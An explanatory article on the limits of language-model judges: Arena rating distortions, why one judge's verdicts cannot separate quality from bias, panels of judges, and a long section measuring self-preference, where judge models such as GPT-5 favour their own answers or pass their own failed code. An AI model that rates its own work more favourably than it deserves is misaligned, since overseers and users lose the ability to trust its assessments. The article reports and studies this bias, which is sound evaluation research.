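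Frequent appearances don't by themselves raise a model's rating, but they give its developer more prompts and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons, and the version trained on 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. The gain didn't carry over to the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where the score fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena pointed out that a model judged the Arena-Hard comparisons, and that they don't show how much the training would improve a rating from human voters.

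Removing old models can change the ratings of those that stay. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. These removals matter because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English, for instance, rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind and 20 percent on the second, and the prompts gradually moved from the first kind to the second. When D left halfway through, B kept its early wins and never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger. The final order of the four models differed from the order when D stayed. The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much this happened on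 Arena. In its reply, Arena said it would start marking retired models explicitly.

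## What the verdicts of a model judge can and cannot establish

More opponents, a stable anchor and a full round robin make ratings easier to compare, but they don't test whether the judge prefers the right answers. When the judge is a language model, critics object that the ratings are circular. The argument has four premises:

- A rating summarises a judge's verdicts.
- The verdicts apply the judge's own standard of a good answer.
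- The judge shares that standard, including its blind spots, with the contestants.
- Nothing else in the data checks the standard.

If all four are true, a high rating shows that the judge agrees with the rated model, but it doesn't by itself show that the model's answers are good.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out that models from one family often have similar training data and knowledge gaps, so a judge may miss a related model's mistakes and overrate it. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further, arguing that producing an answer and evaluating one are judgements of the same kind, so one can't justify the other, and that neither a better model nor a better-calibrated judge would help.

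Unless someone tests a model judge, its ranking shows only which outputs it prefers, just as an untested wine critic's ranking shows only which wines the critic prefers. This would be true even if the judge and the contestants shared no blind spots. Shared blind spots matter because they make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If a judge and a contestant learned a subject independently and agree on an answer, they are probably right, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. If they learned it from the same faulty source, they would agree whether or not the answer was right.

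A circular rating can still be accurate. If the judge's standard were perfect, the ratings would be correct, but the verdicts alone would give nobody a reason to believe so. Circularity therefore differs from the problems in the previous sections. Ratings would be relative even if the judge were known to be right, and more comparisons reduce random noise but not circularity. Bias is a systematic departure from quality and need not be circular. For example, a person who prefers long answers, whoever wrote them, is a biased judge.

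A biased judge can still rank models in the right order. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), 11 language models marked nine models' answers to trivia questions, and some models served in both roles. One judge, Mistral 7B, agreed only moderately with people on individual answers, scoring 0.66 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Yet its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. The paper compares such a judge to a strict teacher, who gives everyone lower marks but may leave the order unchanged.

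### Why one judge's verdicts can't separate quality from lean

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals the difference between their strengths. That strength can combine two things, the quality of a contestant's answers and the judge's lean, meaning how much the judge favours those answers beyond what their quality warrants. For a judge r, with q for quality and b for lean,

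log-odds that r prefers A to B = (q_A − q_B) + (b_A,r − b_B,r)

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind with an extra term for position.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 60 percent of comparisons, which makes the log-odds 0.405. A may be better by 0.405 and the judge neutral. The two may be equally good and the judge biased towards A by 0.405. Or A may be worse by 0.405 and the judge biased towards A by 0.81. All three explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts from this judge can't show which is right. The shift invariance described earlier leaves the gaps between ratings unchanged, but here even the order of A and B is uncertain.

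A common way to correct for a feature that might sway the judge, such as length, is to add it to the regression and subtract its estimated effect. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that the verdicts can't determine the size of that effect. Each answer has one fixed length and its own unknown quality, so an analyst who assumes a larger length effect can fit the verdicts equally well by lowering the estimated quality of the long answers. The researchers checked this on 48 pools of answers, using four judges. They set the length effect to different values, refitted everything else, and measured how much worse the model explained the verdicts. The fit never got worse, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

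The software still reports a "corrected" rating, because the analyst's prior or penalty selects one of the equally good explanations. That choice in effect assumes that length is unrelated to quality and treats any link between length and winning as bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built test answers for which this assumption held, mixing true and false statements and adding empty elaboration to some. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the ranking found 50 percent of the five best answers without the correction and 82 percent with it. On a set of human-scored summaries, where longer ones did tend to be better, the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52 to 43 percent.

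A column that records whether a contestant belongs to the judge's family has the same problem. Katoch and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 favoured its own family by 0.411 log-odds on MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts. If two models were equally good and only one belonged to GPT-4's family, that model would win about 60 percent of the time, equivalent to a lead of 71 Elo points. They give no margin of error for the 0.411 estimate, and one judge's verdicts can't yield such an estimate without a further assumption.

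Position bias is easier to measure because swapping two answers changes their position but not their quality. The same approach works for length if the judge compares a short and a long version of the same content. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues built their pools from such pairs, the verdicts did contain information about the length effect, and larger pools contained more. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 biases of model judges and tests for most of them by altering an answer or the instructions, for instance by adding an invented citation. This approach only partly works for family resemblance, because an editor can rewrite one model's answer in another's style but can't remove a factual error that the judge shares without also changing the answer's quality.

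### What a panel of judges adds

If several judges compare answers from the same models, their disagreements show how their biases differ but don't reveal a bias they all share, because a shared bias raises a model's rating just as better answers would.

Suppose A and B are equally good, and three judges each make the same number of comparisons. Each judge is either neutral or prefers A 60 percent of the time. The table shows A's lead when an analyst pools all the verdicts and when the analyst counts only the majority verdict on each pair of answers. The majority figures assume that the judges' verdicts vary independently of one another from prompt to prompt.

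| Judges leaning towards A | A's wins, pooled | A's lead, pooled | A's wins, by majority | A's lead, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| One | 53.3% | 23 | 55% | 35 |
| Two | 56.7% | 47 | 60% | 70 |
| Three | 60% | 70 | 64.8% | 106 |

Pooling the verdicts of a judge that leans towards A with those of two neutral judges reduces A's false lead from 70 points to 23. If all three judges lean towards A, the lead stays at 70. Majority voting among those three raises it above 70, because it averages out their random variation but keeps their shared bias.

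The panel can't show which judge is neutral either. If one judge prefers A 60 percent of the time and the other two split evenly, the first may be biased toward A, or A may be better and the other two biased against it. Counting judges helps only if their biases are independent, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one panel of nine contained only about two independent votes' worth of information.

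Some methods aim to estimate quality from a panel of judges without any known answers. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge a sensitivity, so that less careful judges count for less, and proves that enough verdicts determine the compared models' scores up to a common shift. However, its formula has no term for bias, so any bias the judges share becomes part of those scores.

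*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for biases that judges share. One version of its method assumes that quality causes the strongest pattern of agreement among judges and treats weaker patterns as bias. This is reasonable if the judges mostly respond to quality, but if they respond more strongly to polish than to correctness, the method will treat polish as quality. The paper suggests adding a small set of human ratings, or using another rule of thumb, where the assumption may fail. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, proves why some such addition is necessary. In a simple model where quality and one irrelevant feature both affect the judges' scores, even an unlimited number of scores can't reveal which is which.

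### The same problem with human examiners

Examination boards have long faced a similar problem, because one examiner marks more strictly than another. A standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, a relative of Bradley–Terry for marks instead of comparisons. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

log-odds of the next higher mark over the current one = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold for that mark

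If raters mark overlapping sets of work, the model can estimate how strict each rater is compared with the others and adjust the marks. The raters' average severity remains arbitrary, and analysts usually set it to zero.

In a pairwise comparison, a judge's general strictness cancels out because it affects both answers equally, but a bias towards one contestant does not. Such a bias is like an examiner's generosity to pupils from only one school, which the formula for severity doesn't cover. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition treats a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured, and not as a reason to adjust the model. One examiner's favouritism can therefore show up as a poor fit. If every examiner favours the same school equally, the model fits well and that school's pupils appear better than they are. The study of summaries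 fits the Rasch model separately to human and language-model raters, so the two kinds of rater can at least be compared.

### Can a judge recognise answers that it couldn't produce?

The usual reply to the circularity argument is that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A judge might therefore catch mistakes in other models' answers that it would have made itself. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a reliable check could produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so checking is easier because it avoids the search. Where no exact check exists, as in creative writing, a judge can only estimate quality.

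Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found evidence for this reply by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could give the answer themselves, and when training moved on to other subjects, their ability to give the answer declined faster than their ability to recognise it. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer while accepting both versions as true. A judge that accepts both versions has no factual basis for preferring the current answer to the outdated one.

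*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models check longer reasoning, using 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps and found 58 percent correct. Each model then marked its own solutions, and on most problems it judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had solved correctly. The researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

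The comparison is a weak test, however. A model that approves every step of its own work judges as many steps correctly as it solved, so it needs only to catch more errors than it falsely reports to judge better than it solves. Weak judges in the study approved nearly everything. A fairer measure averages the share of correct steps a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a judge that approves everything scores 50 percent. Across all solutions, GPT-5 scored 86.5 percent and GPT-4.1 only 56.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. This may reflect a blind spot, or the errors may have been harder to see, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them.

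Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one, even in principle. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. It is easy to name two networks with different structures, since any two with different numbers of links will do, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure can be hard. In the paper's tests on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, models were about as accurate at answering as at checking. To check correctly, they had to accept the right option and reject every wrong one. Smaller models were worse at checking.

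Some judges even misjudge answers to questions they can answer themselves. *S2J* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge model misjudged about 24 percent of the problems it could solve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), large models compared a smaller model's answers written with and without a user's feedback, and the researchers counted the answer with feedback as the right choice. The judges chose it 87.7 percent of the time on queries where they could improve their own answers unaided, and 72.2 percent where they couldn't. They recognised some improvements they couldn't make themselves, but their verdicts were less reliable on those queries.

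### Shared errors and answers the judge can't follow

When a judge model shares an error with one contestant, the effect on the verdict depends on whether the other contestant makes it too. If both make it, the verdict depends on something else, such as style. If only one does, the judge picks the wrong answer over the right one. Suppose A and B are otherwise equal, but on a tenth of the prompts A makes an error that the judge shares and B avoids. A wins all of those prompts and half of the rest, or 55 percent altogether, so its extra errors give it a lead of 35 Elo points.

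A judge can also undervalue a correct answer that it can't follow. If it guesses, the gap between the contestants shrinks, as it did with the judge that read the answers only half the time, but their order stays the same. If it chooses the more familiar-looking answer instead, the order can change too. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tested model judges on students' mathematics, unusual formatting or skipped steps confused the judge in 18 of 64 disagreements with human markers, but more often the judge gave too much credit.

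Polished writing can hide errors from a reader who can't judge the substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), none of three models passed the written part of a Polish legal qualification exam. GPT-4.1 did best with 37 points out of 100, yet the examiners noted that its text looked like a real judicial document at first glance. A model judge's marks differed substantially from the human marks. This shows why agreement between the judge and the models it graded would be weak evidence of correctness in such a case, though it doesn't prove that they shared an error.

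### Giving the judge something to check against

Some rankings have no independent check on the judge's standard, but their designers can add one, most simply by giving the judge a correct answer. Chandak and colleagues measured how well the model DeepSeek v3 agreed with a program that could verify answers to a set of hard mathematics problems. Agreement, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.72 when the model judged from the question and response alone, and 0.98 when it also had the correct answer. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem when it can compare the response with a correct answer.

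Source documents can help in the same way. In tests on whether texts were faithful to their sources, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that the best judge without the source material scored 58.7 percent, where guessing would be expected to score 50 percent, while the worst judge with it scored 77.5 percent. Better evidence can also reduce favouritism. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found that a Claude judge gave models of its own family a bonus of 1.4 points when the reference answers were incomplete, but found no such preference when the answers were complete.

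These results weaken the claim in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that calibration can't help. If a judge's verdicts match answers verified by other means, the match is independent evidence for the judge's standard. We still have to assume that the judge will be equally reliable on questions without verified answers, which are often harder or more open-ended than the test questions.

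### Does the argument apply to human judges?

Much of the argument applies to human judges too. A human vote also reflects the voter's standard, and if all voters favour confident answers, their votes can't reveal that preference. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that predictors using only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. This doesn't prove that the voters ignored the content, because better answers may also look better.

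Human judges learn differently from the models they compare, so they are less likely to make exactly the same mistakes. But developers train language models on human writing and often on human preferences, so people and models can share common misconceptions and a preference for confident prose. People can also look things up. The human graders in the study by Chandak and colleagues used web searches, calculators and the reference answers, and spent more than a minute on each response. A model judge with the same tools could do this too, and a casual visitor to a voting site may not bother.

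The difference between human and model judges matters most when the ranking is about human preferences. If a company wants to know which of two chatbots its customers prefer, it can find out directly from the votes of a representative sample of them. A model judge can only predict those votes. If the company wants to know which chatbot gives correct medical advice, the customers' votes need checking just as a model's verdicts do, and a strong model may be a better judge than someone with no medical training.

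## Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model to choose its own answers when it judges a pool that includes them. It isn't always a fault, because a model that writes the better answer in most pairs should choose itself in most pairs. The model is biased only if it chooses itself more often than the quality of its answers warrants. Its verdicts alone can't show whether it does, so measuring this bias requires an outside standard. Researchers have used answer keys, other models and human votes, and their estimates differ a great deal.

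### Deserved and undeserved votes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, describe a judge that compares its own answers with a rival's using three rates:

- Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better.
- LSP, for "legitimate self-preference", is how often the judge chooses itself in those pairs.
- ILSP, for "illegitimate self-preference", is how often it chooses itself when its answer is worse.

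The judge's overall rate of choosing itself, SP, is then

SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP

and its bias is the difference between that rate and the rate it deserves:

Bias = SP − Acc = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The researchers call the first product unearned credit, which comes from pairs where the judge votes for its own answer even though the other is better. They call the second unrecognised merit, which comes from pairs where the judge fails to vote for its own answer even though it is better.

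Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's, and its own answer is truly better in 70 percent of pairs. If it chooses its own answer in 95 percent of those pairs and in 40 percent of the rest, it chooses itself 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 40 = 78.5 percent of the time, which is 8.5 percentage points too often. It wrongly chooses its own answer in 12 percent of all pairs and wrongly chooses the rival's in 3.5 percent. On the Elo scale, these choices give the judge a lead of 225 points over the rival, when its true lead is 147.

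Most of those 8.5 points may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Suppose the judge also compares another model's equally bad answers to the same prompts with the same better answers, and chooses the bad ones 35 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 40 points would then come from the judge favouring its own answer. The other 35 would come from the judge being bad at spotting wrong answers to these prompts.

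A judge that picks winners by coin flip has no preference for its own answers, but it can still appear biased. It chooses itself half the time regardless of quality, so its measured bias is 50 percent minus the share of pairs it should win. A weak model that should win 10 percent of pairs appears to favour itself by 40 percentage points, and a strong model that should win 90 percent appears to be biased against itself by the same amount.

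### Early studies and checkable answers

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who proposed model judges in 2023, called this tendency "self-enhancement". Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied summaries of news articles and found that self-preference was correlated with self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and suggested a different cause. Judges gave higher marks than people did to text with low perplexity, which a model can easily predict.

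A judge that prefers its own summary or chat answer may have written the better one, and there is no answer key to check against. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks that a program can mark (MATH500 mathematics problems, MMLU multiple-choice questions and short MBPP+ programming tasks). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, with each pair shown in both orders. The analysis of bias used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

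The judges that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests. They also chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. On MATH500, 96.6 percent of the votes that Qwen2.5-72B cast for itself in these pairs went to a correct answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time on MATH500 and 73 percent on MMLU.

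Those two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and the judge chooses it in all 96 of those and in 86 percent of the other four. It then casts about 99.4 votes for itself, of which 96.5 percent are deserved. The few undeserved votes hardly affect its average, but they fall on the prompts where its answer was wrong and a second opinion would have been useful.

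Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret the 86 percent as overconfidence in strong models. Another explanation is that the problems a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard, and a judge that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution either. Their study can't separate favouritism from this kind of failure because every comparison includes the judge's own answer.

### Other models as the standard

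Open-ended questions need a different standard. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority verdict of three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate the three models gave those answers. The difference estimates the net bias in the formula above.

The outside verdicts changed the assessment of some judges. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 percent against Llama-3.1-70B, slightly below the 54.5 percent that the outside models gave them. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with those of the Llama model, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0 percent, would have suggested mild favouritism.

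To check the standard, the researchers asked people to compare two Llama models' answers to 100 prompts. People preferred the larger model's answer 63 percent of the time, and the outside models did so 66 percent of the time. The people and the outside models agreed on 74 of the 100 prompts. Two sets of verdicts with those win rates would agree on about 54 prompts by chance, so the standard is informative but far from exact. Any bias that the three outside models share also counts as quality.

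Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. In comparisons against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B by only 2.1. But a model that deserves to win 8 percent of its pairs would overrate itself by about as much as Qwen2.5-0.5B did if it picked winners at random. Finding out whether the small model favoured itself or was guessing required a comparison without the judge's own answer.

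### Replacing the judge's answer with another wrong one

Roytburg and colleagues supplied that comparison. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, and looked for other models whose answers had also lost to the same reference. The judge then compared each of these substitutes with the reference, just as it had compared its own answer. For every prompt, the researchers calculated

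excess = P(judge chooses its own losing answer) − P(judge chooses a substitute that also lost)

and averaged it over the prompts. If several substitutes were available, they used the mean. They presented each pair in both orders and used the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two verdicts. A positive average means that the judge favours its own bad answers over equally bad ones from elsewhere.

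The study applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier papers, including both Chen et al. papers. It covered 16 models, nine data sets and 37,448 comparisons. The table gives some of the results, in percent. The third column is the difference between the other two.

| Judge and test | Chose its own losing answer | Excess over substitutes | Chose a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8 | −0.2 | 50.0 |
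| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4 | −3.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2 | −22.8 | 70.0 |

The smallest Qwen model was guessing. It chose losing answers half the time, whether they were its own or another model's. Against the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B, the excess grew with model size, from −0.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.3 at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. This reverses the earlier conclusion, although Roytburg and colleagues used the answers and outside verdicts that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released. Both can be right because the net figure combines two opposing errors. The 14-billion model chose its own losing answers too often but also overlooked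 some of its winning ones, and these errors nearly cancelled, leaving a net figure of 2.1 points.

On average, 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference survives the control. The paper's introduction and conclusion attribute the other 89.6 percent to the judge's uncertainty, but its abstract describes 89.6 percent as the share of self-preference covered by the findings that remain significant. The results for individual judges confirm the introduction's account. Across the 50 combinations of judge and test other than news summaries, the mean relative drop from the raw rate to the excess is 89.6 percent.

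The judges in those 50 combinations chose their own losing answers 38.8 percent of the time, 4.8 points more than for the substitutes. So about an eighth of the undeserved votes depended on the answer being the judge's own. Results varied widely between combinations, and negative ones cancelled positive ones in the average. Counting the summaries, 28 of 54 combinations had a statistically significant excess. Many of these involved Qwen and the larger Llama models, and more were on MMLU than on MATH500.

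On news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had reported the link between self-preference and self-recognition, no self-preference remained. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo chose other models' losing summaries more often than their own, by 18 to 23 points. That gap is too large to attribute to the judges' bias alone. Both summaries had lost to the same reference, but one may have been much worse than the other. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better.

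The same doubt applies less strongly to the other open-ended tests, and it applies less to tests with an answer key. For mathematics, multiple choice and code, the researchers repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. The excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, stayed near 12 for Qwen2.5-32B, and rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. A third version used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, which reduced the excess for Qwen2.5-32B to 3.9 points, no larger than its standard error. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference.

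These checks support the main result, a large average drop, better than they support the figure for any one judge. Strong models make few mistakes, so their figures rest on small samples, such as the 20 examples for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. That judge's raw rate of 54 percent also differs from the 86 percent that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported for it on the same test, partly because they counted final verdicts instead of averaging probabilities.

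### Marking answers against a list of criteria

A judge can also mark one answer at a time against a rubric, a list of criteria that the answer either meets or fails. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges still favour their own answers when marking this way. They used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with each hidden test as a criterion. The judge decided whether a program would pass the test, and running the program showed whether the judge was right.

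GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed, or 38 percent. For programs by unrelated models, the rate averaged 1.9 percent. The researchers measure self-preference by dividing the first rate by the second. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, where 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Gap in points |
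|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1.3 |

The ratio exaggerates the bias of accurate judges because their denominator is small. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio, but it passed its own failures 20 percentage points more often than those of others, a larger gap than GPT-oss-120B's. Maverick was also a much worse judge, and passed most failed tests regardless of which model wrote the program. GPT-5 still has both the highest ratio and the largest gap.

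Part of GPT-5's result could arise because its mistakes are harder to spot. Its programs passed 94 percent of the tests, and the errors left in good code may be subtle. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similar model at a time and kept only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, each based on 209 to 247 tests. The margins of error were wide, but none of the ranges came near 1.

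This is close to the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. A ratio of 5.5 means that 82 percent of GPT-5's undeserved passes were in excess of what another model's failures on the same test would have received. In their experiments the equivalent share averaged about an eighth. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and the task are different, but they rule out a general claim that self-preference is almost entirely an artefact of hard questions.

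The evidence was weaker on IFEval, a set of prompts with simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was clear for only two. GPT-5 broke only 32 instructions, too few for a useful estimate. Among the open models tested in several formats, self-preference was considerably stronger in pairwise comparisons than in marking by criteria. The researchers suggest that a judge can pick out its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer beside it.

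They also studied HealthBench, which grades medical conversations on criteria that people wrote and no program can check. Their standard was the majority vote of five models from different families. GPT-5 wrongly credited itself 1.54 times as often as it did unrelated models, and gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points on a scale of 100. Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of almost 11 points. But several judges showed no self-preference. The ratio of wrongful credit was 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout, which were both harder on themselves than on others, and 0.90 and 0.93 for the two Claude models.

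The standard included a model from each judge's family, which could hide some bias. Removing the judge's family from the vote raised GPT-oss-120B's result from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's to 1.67. The Llama and Claude results hardly changed.

### Medical questions and human preferences

More recent models show the pattern too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 620 questions that practising doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with their authorship hidden. The paper measures self-preference by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give it. This avoids comparing answers of different quality.

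All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 out of eight, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its gap was only 0.97 places.

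The measured gap slightly overstates how much a judge favours its own answer, because the outside judges favour their own answers too. If each judge lifts its own answer by s places, it pushes the seven other answers down by s places in total, or s/7 each on average. An answer then stands s places too high in its own judge's list and s/7 too low in the others, so the measured gap is 8s/7. A gap of 1.22 places therefore corresponds to a lift of about 1.07.

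Random error matters more for the weakest models. A judge that ranks partly at random moves every answer towards the middle of the list, at 4.5. The outside judges put the answers of Qwen 3.8 27B at about 7, so Qwen could produce its entire effect of 0.32 places by ranking at random just one time in eight. Ansari and colleagues take the Qwen results as a sign that poor models favour themselves as well, but guessing explains them about as easily. Guessing can't explain the two strongest cases, because it would push the answers of Claude Opus 5 down from the top and barely move those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are already near the middle.

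Absolute scores and rankings gave opposite impressions of how GPT-5.6 Terra judged its own answers. It scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It was a strict marker overall, but was stricter with its competitors' answers than with its own. An analyst who looked only at the scores would have concluded that it underrated itself.

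The researchers repeated the test with 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations in which the models played the doctor. The excess was about half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on conversation length. Both experiments used a panel of other models as the standard, and the review by physicians is incomplete, so a judge that disagrees with the panel about its own answer is probably biased but could be right.

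*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and for each pair a person judged which answer was better on each of five criteria. The researchers measured how much more often a model judge favoured its own answers, or those of a related model, than the people and a group of control judges did. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, while LLaMA-3.3-70B was biased against its own by 3.2. In nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with itself or a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points.

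The lean averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety. People called 95 percent of the safety comparisons a tie, which leaves little room for favouritism. Length may account for part of GPT-4o-mini's result. In the six languages other than English, GPT models gave the longest answers on average, and most judges favoured longer answers more than people did. Comparison with the control judges removes the part of this effect that all judges share, but not any extra bias towards length in GPT-4o-mini.

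### Possible causes

Difficulty explains most of the undeserved votes from the older open models, but it does not explain the rest, or most of GPT-5's. Roytburg and colleagues also found that a judge was about as uncertain when it assessed its own losing answers as when it assessed the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments.

Judges might recognise their own text and favour it. When Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each answer, the replies separated biased from unbiased verdicts on LiveCodeBench. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge correctly claimed as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to recognise. On IFEval the two groups hardly differed. Recognition may not have caused the bias on LiveCodeBench, however. A judge may claim a program because the code looks right to it, and for the same reason pass more of the program's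 failed tests, regardless of who wrote it.

Judges favour their own answers even when they aren't told which model wrote each one. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with the model that had written it, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. If judges were deliberately favouring themselves, the labels should have made this easier. A model that has learned to appear fair might favour itself less when the names are visible, but that wouldn't explain the self-preference found without labels.

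Familiarity is a simpler possible explanation, since a model can easily predict its own text without recognising who wrote it. If familiarity were the whole cause, the bias should vanish when the judge compares its own answers with equally predictable ones from other models. Pombal and colleagues made this comparison for the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity. The ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, which is little or no bias, but it was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. These open models had shown little bias on the first two tests to begin with, so the LiveCodeBench result is more informative, and it counts against familiarity as a complete explanation. Less predictable answers couldn't settle the question because hardly any of them were the judge's own.

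Style may matter in a way that perplexity doesn't capture. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style, with little change to their content. The net self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. Training two different models on the same data also reduced the bias of both. These results are consistent with judges favouring their own style. But a good rewrite also improves weak answers, which narrows the gap in quality. The coin-flip effect from guessing shrinks as that gap narrows, so it, rather than style, may explain some of the fall.

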